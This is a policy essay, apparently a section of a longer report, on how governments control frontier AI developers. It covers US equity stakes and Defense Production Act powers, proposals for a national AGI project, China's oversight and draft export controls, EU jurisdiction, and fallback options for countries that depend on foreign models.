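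The legal basis for many of these deals is uncertain. Congress has authorised only a handful of agencies to hold shares, such as the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. The Commerce Department relied on the Chips and Science Act, which subsidises chipmaking. An Intel shareholder has sued, arguing that this law gives no power to demand equity (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon bought its MP Materials stock under the Defense Production Act. That law lets the president arrange purchases and subsidies but doesn't explicitly mention shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

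The same report describes a House bill that would keep any stake bought under the Act below 15%. Officials would have to show that the company couldn't raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and would have to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. A Senate defence panel has proposed its own limits on the Pentagon's investments and a board to oversee them, according to Williams (2026) in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

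In June 2026 Trump said the US government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic stayed out. A month later Sam Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). A Senate bill, S. 4825, would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund. The fund would have votes and board seats, and would pay money to the public as it grew. The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

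These plans are largely about sharing AI's profits, and they could make the government a worse regulator. Suppose a safety delay would cut the value of an $800 billion developer by a tenth. The government would lose $4 billion if it owned 5% of the company and $40 billion if it owned half, a loss the fund's beneficiaries would notice. If only some developers hand over shares, the government also has a reason to favour them over their competitors.

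Voting rights could counteract a government's financial interest in fast releases. With half the votes, a government could tell the company to buy a safeguard that protects outsiders but loses money for shareholders, such as the $500 million one in the earlier example. Altman's 5% would give the state that financial interest but little power to slow releases, which is probably the worst combination for security.

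### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make industry supply the armed forces. Three parts remain in force. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and decide where scarce supplies go. Title III pays companies to expand production. Title VII includes powers to collect information. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

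The Act's force against an AI developer therefore depends on what the government wants.

| Demand | Strength of the government's case |
|---|---|
| Report on training and safety tests | Fairly strong: the Biden administration did this under Title VII |
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Strong: agencies regularly use this power, including for software |
| Supply a model without its usage policy | Contested |
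| Retrain a model to remove its built-in limits | Weaker, because this looks like a new product |
| Hand over ownership of the company | None since 1953 |

Hegseth's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 was probably about the usage policy. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how each side could have argued. The Pentagon could have said that Claude without the policy is the same model on different terms, and that the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could have said that the policy is part of its product, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without one. A federal regulation lets companies refuse orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government,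 although presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

An order to retrain Claude would face more obstacles. A court might doubt that Congress meant a production law to cover redesigning a product. If training a model is a form of expression, the order might also force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In 2016 a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but that case arose under a weaker law. The Pentagon also had less need for retraining, because the usage policy was not built into the model.

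No court had to rule on the threat, because the administration had apparently dropped it within three days in favour of the supply-chain designation, Lawfare reported. The two measures contradicted each other, since one would have treated Claude as essential to national defence and the other treated it as a danger. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of seeking "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Even a legally doubtful threat can make a company comply, because refusing an order under the Act can be a crime. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and immediately go to court.

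*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes the Biden administration's reporting requirement as it took effect. The requirement appears to be the only use of the Act to regulate AI developers. Republicans called it overreach.

The Act might also let a president centralise AI development without taking over any company. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the government could direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise get them without badly disrupting the civilian market. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the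 courts.

A less coercive part of the Act could help with the antitrust problem. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence against antitrust claims. Developers that want to slow down together could in principle ask for such an agreement. But officials would have to accept that a slowdown served national defence, and this administration has already dismissed the companies' request for an exemption.

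Presidents have also stretched the meaning of national defence. In October 2026 the administration used the Defense Production Act to put $42 million into a gas pipeline and up to $50 million into a power transmission project, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Republican House members who faced serious challengers in the November elections joined both announcements. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

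Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The House bill would renew it until 2031 and allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would be a mild limit, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### Proposals for a single project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner didn't think literal nationalisation was necessary. He expected developers and cloud companies to join with the government more or less voluntarily, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. He also expected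 the core researchers to work at a secure site.

He argued that no start-up could keep the key secrets from Chinese intelligence, that private executives should not command such a powerful weapon, and that competing companies would cut corners on safety. He expected civilian uses to follow, as they had with nuclear energy.

By December 2026 his forecast looked about half right, although his dates have not yet passed. Officials had become much more involved in AI, but the leading developers still owned their models, competed with one another and sold to the public.

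The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea soon after he wrote. In its 2024 report, it urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes sharing such a project with allies. The United States, allied governments and companies would start with a pilot, increase investment if it worked, gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one country or one company. Countries would have a strong reason to join because the partners would control access to the most advanced chips.

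The plan assumes that better models will keep requiring vastly more computing power. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could afford that alone, and a project that large would be hard to hide. He accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved quickly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

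Politics may be a bigger obstacle. The US government makes British testers wait for new American models, so it is unlikely to build the next one with Britain. The Manhattan Project is also a bad precedent, because British scientists joined it in 1943 and then lost access to American atomic secrets under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but argues that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving AI to private companies. The paper proposes seven safety features:

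- **Reporting:** technical staff report regularly, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and when a model shows listed dangerous abilities. They can also dissent through a representative who keeps their names secret.
- **Pauses:** staff or leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage needs a positive case that it is safe.
- **A board:** technical experts can block new training runs, with legal authority from Congress.
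- **Audit:** a team that doesn't manage the risks estimates how large they are.
- **A geopolitics division:** specialists follow rival countries' progress and plan for theft, threats of attack or an internal seizure of power.
- **Verification:** researchers develop ways to check compliance with future international limits on AI.
- **Limits on automated research:** the board decides how much AI systems may do to speed up the project's own work.

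CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, is a useful precedent for fast reporting. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The expert board is harder to guarantee, because courts might not stop a president from dismissing its members. The board would matter most when a president wanted to go faster than its members advised.

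### Taking over the companies

A US president probably can't nationalise an AI company without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate the owners fairly. Google and Meta develop AI models as part of larger businesses worth far more than a trillion dollars, so the government would have to buy businesses it didn't want or separate the AI work from the rest.

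In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs" while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. This is the strongest form of the democratic argument for state control. But voters might find a secret government programme even harder to supervise than a company that sells its products openly.

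Opponents come from several political traditions. Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every technological revolution prompts similar calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the calls were always wrong, and atomic weapons are an obvious case where they were right. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for calling Democrats socialists and then welcoming federal stakes in private companies.

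Company leaders have offered the state money or cooperation more readily than control. Altman's proposed 5% stake would leave OpenAI's management in charge. Amodei wants binding rules but fears too much state power. Both men would lose a great deal from nationalisation, so their opposition to it is weak evidence that it would fail.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
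|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Most workers did not know what they were building | Companies sell models to the public, and many employees know how they work |
| Number of developers | One American project, with British and Canadian help | Several companies in the United States, and more in China |
| Civilian demand | None during the war | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Capital | About $2 billion of public money, or $30–40 billion today | Up to $828 billion of infrastructure spending by five companies in one year |
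| Foreign rivals | Germany, whose programme was far behind | China, whose best models are some months behind |
| Ease of copying | The Soviet Union needed four more years, even with stolen designs | Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy at once |

The difference in capital weakens one of the usual reasons for a state project. In 1942 no company would have paid for an atomic bomb, because there was no market for one. In a single year, AI companies already spend more than twenty times the Manhattan Project's total budget, using money from customers and investors. If a secret project shut down the companies' commercial services, taxpayers would have to replace much of that money.

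Civilian demand also makes it harder for a government to take over an AI company. The Manhattan Project had no civilian customers, but a government that took over OpenAI would have to run a large consumer business or shut down a service that many people rely on. It could take over only the most advanced research and leave existing products with the company, but that research would soon be used in new products, so the boundary would keep moving.

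Because AI models are easy to copy, stolen weights are useful much sooner than stolen bomb designs. This makes secrecy more valuable, which supports the comparison. But secrecy would also be harder to achieve, which weakens it, because the basic methods are already public and Chinese developers have strong models of their own. The comparison works best for unreleased models inside a few companies, which foreign spies strongly want to obtain.

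### What a single project would gain and lose

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing the weights of their best model to spies in a given year, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 41%. A single project with equally good defences would cut that to 10%, and government protection might cut it further. But a successful thief would get everything the country had, and Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite government protection.

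A single project would also end the race between American companies. No company would need to release a model early to beat a competitor, and a decision to pause would bind everyone without an antitrust waiver. But development wouldn't necessarily slow down, because the Commission's plan was explicitly to race China, and the project's staff would still be under pressure to finish first. Chinese leaders would probably see a national AGI project as an attempt to gain a decisive military advantage, and might respond with their own project, or with espionage and sabotage. Private competition frightens them too, but it is easier to present as ordinary business.

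Having a single decision-maker helps only if the decisions are good. Even if the June 2026 shutdown was a mistake, it left other companies' models available, and officials had to answer to Congress and the press. In a single secret project, officials could make a similar mistake with every frontier model, and few people outside the project would know.

A single project would also leave the state without alternative developers. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to other developers within hours. Competing companies also try different methods and find faults in one another's models, as Amazon did with Fable 5. A single project could fund rival teams, but they would have the same leaders. Private companies could no longer check the government by refusing its demands, and the project would concentrate the power that makes an AI-enabled coup possible.

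The government could get much of the extra security without common ownership. It could host several companies' most sensitive research at protected sites, as Gekker and colleagues suggest. It could also require the same defences at each site and leave the weights and ordinary products with their developers. The companies would still race one another, so the arrangement would need binding rules on when they must stop.

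## China, Europe and countries that depend on foreign developers

The United States can debate whether to own its AI developers because most of the leading ones are based there. China also has strong developers, and controls them more tightly without owning most of them. The European Union has few strong developers, and splits authority over AI between its own institutions and national governments. Most other countries rely on models that foreign companies built under foreign law, so they have to plan for losing access.

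### How China steers its AI companies

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not state-owned, but they need the government's permission for much of what they do. The table separates what Chinese authorities may do from what they are known or reported to have done.

| Means | Legal power | Known or reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The internet regulator can keep an AI service from the public or order its withdrawal | 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024 |
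| Finance | State funds can buy shares, and planners can block foreign takeovers | A state fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021, with a board seat |
| Procurement | The armed forces can buy AI or download published models | Reuters found about a dozen army tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025 |
| Travel limits | Officials can stop people leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security" | Some AI staff at private companies reportedly need approval to travel |
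| Intelligence law | Organisations and citizens must "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work | Little public evidence about AI developers, because requests are secret |

Registration is the most routine of these powers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. These requirements are much closer to a licence than anything in Executive Order 14409, but the tests mainly cover banned political content, not hacking ability.

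Private funding limits the state's financial influence over AI companies. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials have discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The army tenders are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the army can run them without the company's help or knowledge.

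China's travel limits came into force on 15 September 2026. They allow exit bans on people who break the rules on technology exports, and bans of six months to three years on people who engage in illegal activities abroad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses these powers only "after there are cases of implementation" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state companies. Leading AI specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the spouses and children of some executives, now reportedly need approval to leave the country (정 (2026), *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, summarising a Bloomberg report).

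### Are Chinese developers arms of the state?

People who call Chinese AI companies arms of the state usually cite China's intelligence law, which gives companies very little room to refuse government demands. Anthropic criticised the Pentagon in public, sued it and won one of its two cases. No leading Chinese developer is known to have challenged the Chinese army in a similar way. The American government can also compel companies to hand over data in secret, but they can challenge such orders before judges it can't easily remove.

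Chinese companies have a duty to obey the government, but they also have their own aims and have repeatedly acted against its wishes. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, China's state planner ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

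In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned seven AI companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation. It is investigating in particular whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed sensitive data about their users to Anthropic's Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator has not decided on any penalty and can act without a court. If the companies had simply been carrying out state policy, the regulator would have had little reason to question their staff about it.

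Chinese AI companies compete for customers and money like other companies, but they probably could not resist a determined demand from the state. Foreign governments should therefore pay attention to how they use Chinese models. A ministry that types its plans into a service in China has to assume that Chinese intelligence could obtain them. If it runs a downloaded copy on its own isolated computer, it sends nothing to China, though it should still test the copy for hidden flaws and political bias.

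### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require permission to export the other 26. The commerce ministry said it was routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

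The restrictions would cover a large model's core technology if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion weights, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine analysis, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models over the size limit. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on "core data", the category that Chinese law treats as most sensitive for national security.

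Under the Chinese draft controls, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls apply to transfers of the underlying technology, for example when a company licenses a model abroad or installs it on a foreign server. Howard Lutnick's June order against Anthropic covered mere use of a model, which was its weakest point legally. The Chinese draft avoids that problem and would harm ordinary customers much less.

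The draft exempts technology that is already public, including models with published weights, so the government's best chance to stop a model from spreading comes before publication. Companies must register before they export a listed technology, even while the rules are still in draft. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

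China's leaders have not decided how often to use that chance. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both open-source AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American models. They also mean that companies with too few chips don't have to serve every foreign user themselves.

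Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of models such as Kimi K3, so officials must have considered the risk acceptable. This may overstate how deliberate the decision was, since officials may not have tested the models thoroughly or agreed on a policy in time. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds than dissidents' use of AI, because the state already monitors its domestic internet closely.

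### What published weights do to later control

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. To limit misuse of the open release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

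| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth, probably because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anyone who found the released model too weak could also download DeepSeek's, which did slightly better on the same test. One developer's restraint does little to protect the public when a competitor publishes a similar model without the same restraint.

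Users can also retrain an open model, but filtering its original training data can still help. In a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of small models' training data, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material. The result may not apply to hacking, which depends less on specialised facts than biological weapons do.

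In June the Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline in one evening. If the Chinese government gave Moonshot the same order after its model's weights were public, Moonshot could close its own service, but every downloaded copy would keep working. No government can close accounts, add filters or read usage records on computers it doesn't know about. Governments can still prosecute attackers, regulate data centres on their own territory and use the model to find weaknesses before criminals do.

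They can also test the model without asking the developer, as American and British government testers did with Kimi K3. NIST found that it was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, the most capable open model in that field a month earlier. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A hospital or power company would therefore have roughly four to seven months between when a closed model can first find a flaw in its systems and when an open model can do the same.

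### Why Europe has two authorities over one technology

The Treaty on European Union says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The members share a market, but each runs its own army and intelligence services. The AI Act follows the same division by exempting AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them.

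The word "exclusively" matters because general-purpose AI has many uses. The French developer Mistral, for example, sells models to the public and also signed an agreement with France's defence ministry that became public in January 2026.

| Use of the same model | Main authority |
|---|---|
| Mistral sells access across the European Union | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| A contractor builds a targeting system on it, only for the French army | France |
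| Police use it in ordinary criminal investigations | French regulators, under the AI Act |
| The contractor later sells the army's system to a civilian port | French regulators, under the AI Act |

If Mistral reports a serious flaw in the model to the Commission, the Commission can require a fix in the version on the market, but it can't order the French army to stop using its own system. French intelligence might meanwhile learn that foreign spies are exploiting the flaw. The EU treaties let France withhold that information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so the Commission and France could each lack information that the other has and both need.

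Governments have a good reason for the exemption, because the Commission has no army and would struggle to assess a secret weapon. But a government can abuse it by describing the surveillance of protesters as national security. European courts offer some protection. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies when a government makes telephone companies hand over customers' data, even if the government cites national security. The same reasoning would probably apply if France ordered Mistral to monitor its civilian customers.

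Sharing information about dangerous models would help more than transferring responsibility for military AI to the EU. Member states could agree to warn the European Commission about flaws in models on the civilian market, as long as they could remove details that would expose their sources.

### What the June shutdown meant abroad

Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, when Anthropic switched them off because of an order from the US government, which those customers had not elected and could not easily sue. Allies were treated no better than rivals, and in early July Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" organisations in the United States. A European power company using Mythos to look for flaws in its control systems, for example, would have lost that help. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in July that the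 shutdown had badly damaged American hopes of exporting AI.

Switching to a Chinese service would not remove the danger. The October draft does not restrict online access, but in June and July Chinese officials discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed.

Governments have six main ways to reduce their dependence. All of them leave something that a foreign government could still take away.

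| Remedy | What a country could still lose | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | The foreign chips needed to train the next one | IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years |
| Open-weight model | Later versions, if the developer stops publishing | Singapore's SEA-LION, one version of which builds on Alibaba's Qwen | S$70 million (about US$52 million) for the initial programme |
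| Computing on home soil | Models under foreign licence, and replacement chips | Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer | £225 million |
| Contract guarantee | The service, if a government order overrides the contract | Microsoft's 2025 promises to European governments | Not public |
| Shared testing | Early access to new models | British and American tests of Kimi K3 | About $80 million a year for the whole British institute |
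| Alliance | Whatever its strongest member withholds | Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group | $1–50 million for each of three planned projects |

### Choosing between the remedies

India's government subsidises computing power for domestic developers through the IndiaAI Mission. One of them, Sarvam AI, presented a model with 105 billion weights in February 2026. Such a model can serve Indian languages and keep public services running if a foreign supplier withdraws. But India is very unlikely to match the most advanced models this way. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion weights, and five American companies planned to spend over 600 times the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

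India also still depends on foreign suppliers for hardware. In *Deterrence in the New AI Age*, a paper for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, Dev estimates that India has about 20% of the world's chip designers but imports over 90% of the raw materials that its chip industry uses. India has attracted $9.6 billion of investment in semiconductors, though most of the new plants assemble and package chips instead of making advanced ones.

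Dev recommends that the armed forces buy from several countries and run small, specialised models on drones and other equipment. These models can use older types of chip that are easier to obtain, and they keep working when an enemy or a supplier cuts the connection. This is a sensible answer to the Starlink problem, but the small models wouldn't replace a frontier model for work such as finding software flaws, which takes far more computing power than a drone can carry.

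Domestic computers are useful only with a model that the country is free to run. If Fable had been installed on Isambard-AI in Bristol, Lutnick's order would still have covered it, because the order restricted transfers to foreigners wherever the computer was. A country with a copy of an open model faces no such restriction. Kimi K3's weights would take up nearly three terabytes at one byte each, so about 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold them. At around $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.1 million, before buildings, electricity and staff. A health ministry could afford that, but most individual hospitals could not, and serving a whole country would take many more chips.

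Contracts offer cheaper but weaker protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. A court challenge could help if the order came with weeks of notice, but Fable went offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, and the only known customer lawsuit began eleven days later. A government should still ask its suppliers for notice, refunds and help with moving its data, but it can't rely on a contract to keep an emergency service running.

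Britain has invested in testing as well as computing. Its testers have given it knowledge that few other governments have, including early evidence of what Mythos could do. But when the White House gave American testers priority in September, Britain had to wait. Britain could pass a law requiring a test before companies sell a frontier model there. Companies might respond by launching late in Britain, and the law would not give the government access to models that companies never release.

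Joining an alliance also offers little protection by itself. Britain, Japan and South Korea had joined Pax Silica before June, and their citizens lost access to Fable like everyone else. The group's founding declaration is not binding and deals mainly with supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. Allies would benefit more from an agreement that exempted their users from emergency export controls, or at least gave their governments 72 hours' notice, than from another general statement of partnership.

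Most countries would probably get the best value by running an open model on domestic computers as a fallback for essential services, after their own experts or a trusted ally's have tested it. They can keep buying better foreign models for everything else. A domestic frontier model would give more independence, but only a few countries could pay for one every year.

### What governments agreed in 2026

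International meetings in 2026 produced many statements about AI but few commitments on security. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the summer's meetings.

| Meeting | What governments agreed or discussed on security | What they left to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February | 35 of 85 countries endorsed voluntary principles on human responsibility for weapons; the United States and China did not | Rules for their own armed forces |
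| G7, Évian, June | Leaders discussed supply chains and sharing reports of incidents; their AI commitments centred on protecting children | Testing, release and export of models |
| Pax Silica, Washington, June | Ten new partners joined, and 35 countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth | Whether to restrict an ally's access |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | All 193 members could take part; the Secretary-General renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons | Any binding limits |
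| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization; a Chinese action plan included security governance | Control of their own developers |
| G20, Chapel Hill, September | Nothing on security in *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which covers jobs and training | All security measures |

The G7 leaders met three days after the Fable shutdown began, with Anthropic executives among their guests. They adopted no rule on how much notice a government should give allies before cutting off a model. The leaders' texts also did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's system for developers to report how they manage risks, which G7 ministers had updated in May.

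In consultations before the UN meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' order is reasonable for a country with few computers or engineers, because it needs both to test a model or run a fallback. The UN's scientific panel gave governments a common account of the risks but deliberately made no policy recommendations, because its chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

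The United States and China are building separate groups of partners. These groups may help each side organise its allies, but a hacking model published in either country can reach criminals in both. The two governments could make a limited agreement to warn each other about dangerous published models without trusting each other with their secrets. The UN dialogue could discuss such an agreement in New York in May 2027, at the last session in its current mandate.
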